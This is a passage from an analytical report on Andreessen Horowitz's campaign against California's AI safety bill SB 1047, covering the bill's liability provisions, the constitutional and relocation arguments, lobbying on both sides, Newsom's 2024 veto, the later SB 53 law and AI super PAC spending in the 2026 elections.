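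The AI company Anthropic had asked for that change, and Brookings thought it greatly weakened the bill. The final text allowed the large fines only for a violation that caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or that posed an imminent threat to public safety. This was closer to what Wiener had described, although a single injury could still be enough for a fine. The clause listed injunctions separately, without that condition, so on the wording alone a judge could still have ordered a developer to carry out an overdue audit before anything had gone wrong. Brookings, however, wrote that the Attorney General could now sue only when critical harm was imminent or had already occurred.

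### When someone else caused the harm

The bill would not have made developers automatically liable for other people's crimes. The Attorney General would have had to show that the developer broke one of its own duties and, to obtain a large fine, that this violation caused harm or created an imminent threat.

Suppose a terrorist had downloaded a covered model, removed its safeguards and used it to help build a biological weapon that killed thousands of people. Under the final text, the developer's protocol had to describe how its tests assessed the risk of such tampering. The Attorney General could have asked whether the company ran those tests, what it learned and whether a careful developer would have released the model anyway. If the company had tested the model well and the remaining risk was reasonable, it would not have broken the law, despite the deaths. If it had never considered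 what would happen without the safeguards, it would have been in serious legal trouble.

The definition of critical harm gave developers further protection. It required that a model had caused or "materially enabled" the harm, while the June rewrite had said only "enabled". It excluded harm from information available elsewhere, so a developer would not have faced a claim if a terrorist had learned from its model only what was in a public textbook. The final text also excluded harm if the developer's own creation, storage, use or release of the model had not materially contributed to it.

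Midha compared the bill to holding carmakers liable for every accident caused by a driver who had modified the car. He was right that a stranger's modifications did not end the original developer's responsibility. The version of the bill available when the interview appeared expressly counted capabilities that only later fine-tuning would reveal. But the bill did not cover every accident, and developers would have been liable only if they were at fault. A fairer comparison would be a carmaker that fits a speed limiter, knows that owners can easily remove it and never tests how the car behaves without it. A careful developer has to expect such tampering, because, as Brookings noted, people could remove the safeguards from leading open models in 45 minutes for less than $2.50.

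The analogy supports a stronger argument, which Midha did not develop. A carmaker can recall a dangerous car, but a developer that has published a model's weights cannot get them back. It has to judge all the risks when it releases the model, and a jury would review that judgement after a disaster, when the danger looks obvious. The comparison with other developers' protocols would have given a company some defence against hindsight, though the bill called that factor "relevant but not conclusive".

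Midha proposed "zero liability at the model layer" and wanted the law to target malicious users instead. That would have gone well beyond defeating SB 1047. If Wiener was right that injured people can already sue a careless developer, zero liability would take that right away.

### The constitutional objections and the threat to leave

Andreessen Horowitz also warned that courts might strike the law down, partly for vagueness. The Constitution requires laws, especially criminal ones, to give fair notice of what they forbid. Ramaswamy complained that the definition of artificial intelligence left words such as "outputs" and "environments" undefined and might cover ordinary software. That hardly mattered, because the bill imposed duties only for programs that also passed the computing and cost thresholds. Wiener added that the definition resembled the one in President Biden's executive order,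 and that his side had consulted European Union officials to match it to the EU's AI Act. The complaint about "reasonable assurance" was stronger, particularly while officers had to swear to their compliance. The August amendments resolved most of the vagueness argument by removing both the phrase and the oath.

The other ground was the dormant Commerce Clause, a limit that courts infer from Congress's power over trade between the states. Under a test from 1970, a state law is invalid if it burdens that trade too heavily for its local benefits. Ramaswamy called the bill's benefits "essentially nil" because federal law already bans building weapons of mass destruction and carrying out large cyberattacks. But those laws punish attackers, while SB 1047 was meant to make developers of powerful models more careful. Another criminal charge is also unlikely to deter someone planning mass murder.

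Ramaswamy added up the separate opinions in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023) to show that the test still had a majority on the Supreme Court. The pork producers lost that case, and the Court left in place a California law that bars the sale of pork from tightly confined pigs, even when the farm is in another state. The decision does not settle how a court would have treated an AI law, but it is weak support for the idea that California cannot set conditions that affect producers elsewhere.

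Ramaswamy also wrote that nothing in the bill required a developer to have any connection with California. Wiener had said that it applied to anyone "doing business in California", as the state's privacy laws do. Ramaswamy was nearly right about the wording. The bill's final text still defined a developer simply as a person who trains a covered model, and the only local link in its definitions was that "critical infrastructure" meant systems whose loss would do serious damage "in the state". Wiener could have fixed this by adding a short phrase with the business condition, which California's main privacy act includes in its definitions.

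Andreessen Horowitz drew two conclusions from the omission that do not fit together well. If the bill reached developers everywhere, it might have burdened interstate trade, but no company could have escaped it by moving to Texas. Ramaswamy also invoked the presumption that state laws stop at the state's borders, and concluded that developers could avoid the bill by leaving California. If so, the bill would have burdened other states much less, and the constitutional objection would have been weaker. Even then, moving would have helped a company less than Ramaswamy suggested, because the bill also regulated making a model available to the public, and a court could have treated a release to Californians as something done in California.

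The prediction that companies would leave therefore depended on a reading of the bill that Wiener rejected and its wording did not clearly support. Midha had said that "most startups" would have to relocate, but the bill would have imposed no duties on most of them. The firm's letter offered some evidence that California was losing ground. The state ranked ninth for new technology businesses in 2023, San Francisco and San Jose had lost technology jobs, and Tesla had moved its headquarters to Texas. None of that was a response to AI safety rules. Wiener pointed out that California's technology industry had kept growing under strict privacy and climate laws, but that does not show how fast it would have grown without them.

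The letter's most relevant example was that Apple and Meta had said they would withhold some AI products from Europe because of EU regulation. They had done this without moving their offices. On Wiener's reading, a developer that wanted to avoid SB 1047 would also have had to keep its products out of California, and give up its customers in what he called the world's fifth-largest economy.

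## How did the firm campaign against the bill, and why did Newsom veto it?

The Senate passed SB 1047 on 21 May 2024 with only one vote against, and most of the industry's campaign came afterwards. By late June, according to Politico's *‘Little Tech’ brings a big flex to Sacramento* (2024), online hostility to the bill had surged, the trade group Chamber of Progress had launched a petition, and Y Combinator had written to the chairs of two Assembly committees. From the New World, a newsletter that opposed the bill, counted over 140 startups supporting the letter.

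a16z published its interview with Midha on 19 June. He introduced it with a line credited to Pericles, that politics takes an interest even in people who take none in politics. He also reminded readers that the Assembly would vote in August and that Newsom's signature could then make the bill law. Fortune (2024) reported that the firm also released an open letter, about a week before Wiener's reply of 1 July, saying that the bill would stifle open-source AI.

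The firm probably also ran an opposition website. Wiener complained of "a website" without saying whether it belonged to a16z or Y Combinator, but From the New World, an ally, attributed an "opposition landing site" to a16z and had little reason to get that wrong.

In his letter, Wiener complained in part about how Y Combinator and a16z had behaved. He had published an outline of the bill in September 2023 and approached Y Combinator that year, while a16z, he wrote, had become involved later. He was still waiting for a detailed proposal from either firm. Jeremy White and Lara Korte reported in Politico's *Gavin Newsom and Silicon Valley quash AI safety effort* (2024) that founders grilled him at a Y Combinator event in July, where Andrew Ng made a surprise appearance to attack the bill.

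Andreessen Horowitz sent its formal reply, a 14-page letter, on 2 August. The firm promised to work towards "a constructive approach" but proposed no replacement wording, and its most specific request was that Wiener reconsider the perjury clause. Within three weeks legislators had removed that clause and addressed three of the firm's other complaints, about "reasonable assurance", fine-tuning and the shutdown definition. Anthropic and others were also asking for changes, so the overlap does not show who persuaded Wiener.

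Casado did much of the organising. In *A victory for innovation and open source*, Ng thanked him first among the bill's opponents for having "organized significant community efforts".

### Lobbyists and allies

The firm's spending against SB 1047 is hard to establish because California's lobbying reports list the bills a company worked on but give one total for all of them. For example, the Los Angeles Times' *Careful not to stifle innovation, Newsom hesitates on major tech bills* (2024) put Facebook's and Google's combined spending at nearly $800,000 for the first half of 2024, but that covered dozens of other policies as well as SB 1047.

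Transformer's *Gavin Newsom has caved to the billionaires* named Jason Kinney as the Newsom confidant whom a16z had hired as a lobbyist. The newsletter supported the bill. Politico reported more generally that opponents had hired leading lobbying firms, some of whose principals had ties to the governor. Kinney's firm had advertised on its website that he had advised Newsom for "nearly 14 years", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Newsom’s friendship with lobbyist who threw French Laundry party brings questions* (2020). The line disappeared after Newsom drew criticism for attending Kinney's birthday dinner. These reports don't establish whether Kinney and Newsom discussed SB 1047.

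a16z had plenty of company by August. The National Venture Capital Association, in a letter from the NVCA (2024) to the chair of the Assembly Appropriations Committee, warned of harm to innovation and to American leadership in AI. It asked Newsom directly for a veto in September, in the NVCA's *Request for Veto* (2024). Meta, Google and OpenAI also opposed the bill. Their opposition sits awkwardly with a16z's theory that such rules serve the largest companies, although a company can dislike a law that would still hurt its smaller rivals more.

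Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, wrote to Wiener on 7 August and said she rarely commented on state legislation (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024). Wiener answered in *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047* (2024) that her letter was the first he had heard of her concerns. Lofgren and other members of Congress wrote to Newsom on 15 August. Four days later, they acknowledged in another letter that the amendments had improved the bill but still found "substantial problems" in its basic design (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024). Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the House, called the bill "ill informed".

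### Li's op-ed and the charge of lying

Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist often called the "godmother of AI", argued in Fortune that the bill's kill switch would "devastate the open-source community". Her warning fitted the bill's ambiguous spring version better than its July version. She did not disclose that a16z had invested in her AI company, World Labs. The article should have told readers this, though the investment does not show that the firm influenced what she wrote.

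In the last weeks of the legislative fight, the journalist Garrison Lovely and the newsletter Transformer published *Lies and deception*, which included the omission in a broader accusation. They wrote that a16z had built its campaign on "misleading claims and outright lies", which more reputable people then repeated as fact. Pelosi cited Li and the congressional letter, and OpenAI cited Pelosi and the members of Congress in its own letter.

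The first charge was partly right, because Midha's claim about proof of safety was false when a16z published it. But Lovely and Transformer wrongly wrote that the bill had "only ever" asked for reasonable assurance, when the spring version had set a stricter standard. They also accepted Wiener's doubtful account of the early shutdown rule.

Critics showed that a16z had made false statements and had a financial motive, but not that Midha knew he was wrong. Their best evidence of a pattern of false statements came from 2023, when the firm told President Biden that the "black box" problem, the difficulty of understanding how AI models reach their outputs, had been "resolved". A research lead at Google DeepMind called this "massively against the scientific consensus", and Casado later retracted the claim.

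Their account of how the claims spread is less well supported. Citations document the steps from Li to Pelosi to OpenAI, but the step from a16z to Li rests on the investment and the similarity of their arguments. Another of their examples, the congressional letter's claim that developers would have to follow federal guidance that did not yet exist, does not appear in a16z's August letter.

Neither a16z nor Casado responded to the two writers' request for comment. In the August letter, Ramaswamy had defended the statement about criminal liability as accurate and made in good faith, and rejected the description of the firm as fearmongers.

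### The supporters' campaign

The bill also had well-known supporters. In their *Letter to CA state leadership* (2024), the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell and the law professor Lawrence Lessig called it "the bare minimum for effective regulation". Daniel Kokotajlo, who had left OpenAI and accused it of breaching its safety procedures, said in The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley is trying so hard to kill this AI bill* (2024) that he backed the bill partly for its whistleblower protections. Elon Musk supported it, and Anthropic judged the amended version good on balance. According to the supporters' post *SB 1047 was vetoed but public commentary now can assist*, more than 4,000 people called the governor's office in September, over 7,000 signed a petition, and more than 180 artists backed the bill.

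Not all of these people were worried about the same thing. Astral Codex Ten's *SB 1047 our side of the story*, a blog post based on anonymous sources among the supporters, conceded that the actors' union's first letter seemed to be mainly about AI copying its members' voices and taking their jobs. It also said that CalCompute, the public computing cluster, came from a separate Economic Security California Action wish list that the sponsors had merged into the bill.

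Supporters had financial ties of their own. Open Philanthropy, a foundation funded mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, had given millions of dollars to the Center for AI Safety, the charity whose political arm co-sponsored SB 1047. These grants helped build the organisation behind the bill, though they were not a lobbying budget. Dan Hendrycks, who led the center, also advised Musk's company xAI. Astral Codex Ten reported that he gave up about $20 million of equity in another AI company after critics called the stake a conflict of interest.

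Both sides used polls, and opponents released one whose wording Astral Codex Ten considered loaded against the bill. When people from both sides agreed on a neutral question, Californians favoured the bill by 62% to 25%. This shows that the bill was popular once pollsters had described it, but few voters would have known its details otherwise.

### What Newsom wrote

Newsom (2024) gave several reasons in his veto message of 29 September. Some came close to a16z's arguments, and others cut against them.

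| Newsom's reason | a16z's position |
|---|---|
| Regulation should follow a system's actual risks, and cost and computing power may be the wrong test | Agreed that the thresholds were arbitrary |
| Smaller, specialised models may prove just as dangerous, so the bill could give a false sense of security | Feared that the bill would spread to smaller models |
| The bill ignored whether a system worked in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or used sensitive data | Also preferred rules on deployment, but wanted to penalise misuse |
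| The bill might curtail innovation | Agreed, and made this a main theme |
| Rules must keep pace with the technology and rest on evidence about where it is heading | Agreed that fixed limits go out of date, but objected to an agency's power to change them |

a16z and Newsom both objected to the bill's computing threshold, but for different reasons. a16z was concerned that it might catch startups whose models posed little danger, while Newsom was concerned that it might miss dangerous models. A law written to meet Newsom's objection could have covered far more companies than SB 1047, including small ones with specialised models in biology.

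His point about high-risk settings had similar implications. The law firm Covington compared his reasoning to the risk-based approach of Colorado's AI law. Rules of that kind apply to businesses that use AI for important decisions, and many startups build AI products for such decisions. Newsom shared a16z's wish to punish wrongdoers and called for "severe consequences for bad actors", but he also wrote that "safety protocols must be adopted". a16z had listed the safety protocol required by SB 1047 as one of the bill's burdens.

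Newsom's veto message omits most of a16z's legal case. He did not mention startups, open source, the shutdown rule, perjury, vague wording or companies leaving the state. He also disagreed with Ramaswamy's claims about the bill's benefits and interstate trade. He rejected the view that there was no problem to solve, and wrote that "a California-only approach may well be warranted" if Congress did not act.

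Supporters found Newsom's stated concern about small models hard to believe. According to Astral Codex Ten, nobody wanted the bill vetoed for regulating too little. That may be true of the veto, but the staff of the Assembly's privacy committee had raised the same concern in June. However, the veto left large models unregulated as well. Newsom could have signed the bill and asked for another one on smaller models, and his message does not explain why he preferred to start again.

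Newsom also did not say what an "empirical trajectory analysis" would have involved. The bill's yearly updates to the operation thresholds were at least an attempt to keep up with the evidence.

### Did the campaign change the outcome?

The best-known evidence comes from Casado, who said at a Fortune conference in December 2024 that venture capitalists have a bias and should have a voice without leading the debate, "but in that case I was actually driving the conversation". Brice (2024) described the campaign as "a winning crusade" in *A16z’s Martin Casado says he doesn’t want to drive the AI regulation*. But Casado was talking about the public argument, and he could not have known what persuaded Newsom. As a lobbyist on the winning side, he also had good reason to remember his own part as decisive.

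The public argument did reach the governor. Covington reported that on 17 September, twelve days before the veto, Newsom spoke of a "chilling effect, particularly in the open source community". That was one of a16z's main themes, though Li, Ng and many others had made the same point. Bloomberg's *Newsom Says He's Concerned About Chilling Effect of AI Bill* (2024) reported that he was also weighing which risks were demonstrable and which were hypothetical, and that distinction did appear in his veto message.

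The campaign did less well with legislators. Opposition in the Senate grew from one vote to nine, but the bill still passed easily. The final votes were 29 to 9 in the Senate and 49 to 15 in the Assembly, by Astral Codex Ten's count. Overriding a veto takes 27 senators and 54 Assembly members. The Assembly vote was five short, and the legislature had not overridden a governor in more than forty years, so the decision was effectively Newsom's.

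Newsom had reasons to veto the bill that were unrelated to a16z. The state budget depends heavily on taxes paid by wealthy technology workers and investors, and he had already vetoed limits on driverless trucks. In August 2024 he had signed a training partnership with the chipmaker NVIDIA (Governor of California, 2025). Politico called the veto one of his "least surprising moves of the year".

Other opponents also knew Newsom better. Ron Conway, a technology investor who fought the bill, had given more than $100,000 to Newsom's campaign against the 2021 recall, and Pelosi was a close ally. Astral Codex Ten judged a16z the most public and confrontational opponent but "maybe not the one with the most political clout". That judgement deserves some weight because its sources disliked the firm and might have been expected to exaggerate its power. Newsom said that the decision on such a bill depended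 on "who the last person on the call was". a16z probably made the veto easier by turning an obscure state bill into a national controversy, but the evidence does not show that Newsom would have signed the bill without the firm's campaign.

### SB 53 and the elections of 2026

On the day of the veto, Newsom announced that a group of experts, including Li, would advise on safeguards. Teri Olle of Economic Security California told Politico she doubted the group would produce "anything meaningful". Li answered that if founders of AI startups had a conflict of interest, so did the large technology companies that already dominated such discussions.

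Olle's doubts proved wrong. The group published its report in June 2025, and Wiener drew directly on it for a new bill, SB 53, according to Transformer's *SB 53 might actually pass*. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto. SB 53 kept the threshold of 10^26 operations but applied most of its requirements only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. That largely exempts well-funded startups with little revenue, the kind a16z had said SB 1047 would cover.

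The new law requires those developers to publish a safety framework, follow it, and report serious incidents to the state. SB 1047 would have made them liable for catastrophic harm in some cases, but the new law does not. The Attorney General can seek up to $1 million for a violation, while SB 1047 would have allowed at least $10 million for a first offence in the most serious cases. Developers do not need a shutdown capability or an outside auditor.

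a16z still had objections. Collin McCune, its head of government affairs, credited SB 53 with some thoughtful provisions for startups but criticised it for regulating how companies develop AI. His larger complaint was that states were taking the lead on what should be a national market. The firm had also backed the American Innovators Network, which ran more than 90 digital ads aimed at California in the summer of 2025, at a cost of over $50,000, and reported $40,000 of lobbying in the first half of the year. Those figures come from Tech Oversight's *Countdown in Sacramento, Big Tech’s Super PAC Surge*, the work of a group that campaigns against the large technology companies, and they cover several California bills.

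Much larger sums went into elections. Leading the Future is a super PAC, a committee that may spend unlimited amounts on elections if it does not coordinate with candidates. TechCrunch reported in November 2025 that its first target among legislators was Alex Bores, the sponsor of New York's AI safety bill (article preserved by the Longterm Wiki). The filing covered by Bloomberg Government's *Andreessen, Horowitz Boost AI Super PAC to Over $50 Million* (2026) lists $25 million from Andreessen and Horowitz combined. By November 2026 each had contributed a total of $25 million, according to *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026). The committee wants one federal law to override state rules, and *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) describes an effort to punish lawmakers who promote such rules.

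The firm also gained influence in Washington. White House officials and senior Republican aides now regularly call McCune before anyone else outside government when they consider moves affecting AI companies, according to Bloomberg Law's *Andreessen Horowitz’s Rising Influence Over Trump-Era AI Policy* (2026). The Revolving Door Project, a watchdog group, put the firm's lobbying spending at $660,000 for the first quarter of 2026, including spending on cryptocurrency and other issues.

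Voters were less receptive. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) found that by October AI super PACs were changing tactics in response to a backlash from both parties. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reported that most of the Republicans they backed lost too. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) counted $250 million in combined spending by cryptocurrency and AI committees and concluded that most of the money in competitive races went to losing candidates. The firm's side also no longer had the most money. Among AI-focused super PACs, Gage put spending by Leading the Future and its allies at $27.9 million and spending by committees that favoured stricter rules at $44.4 million.
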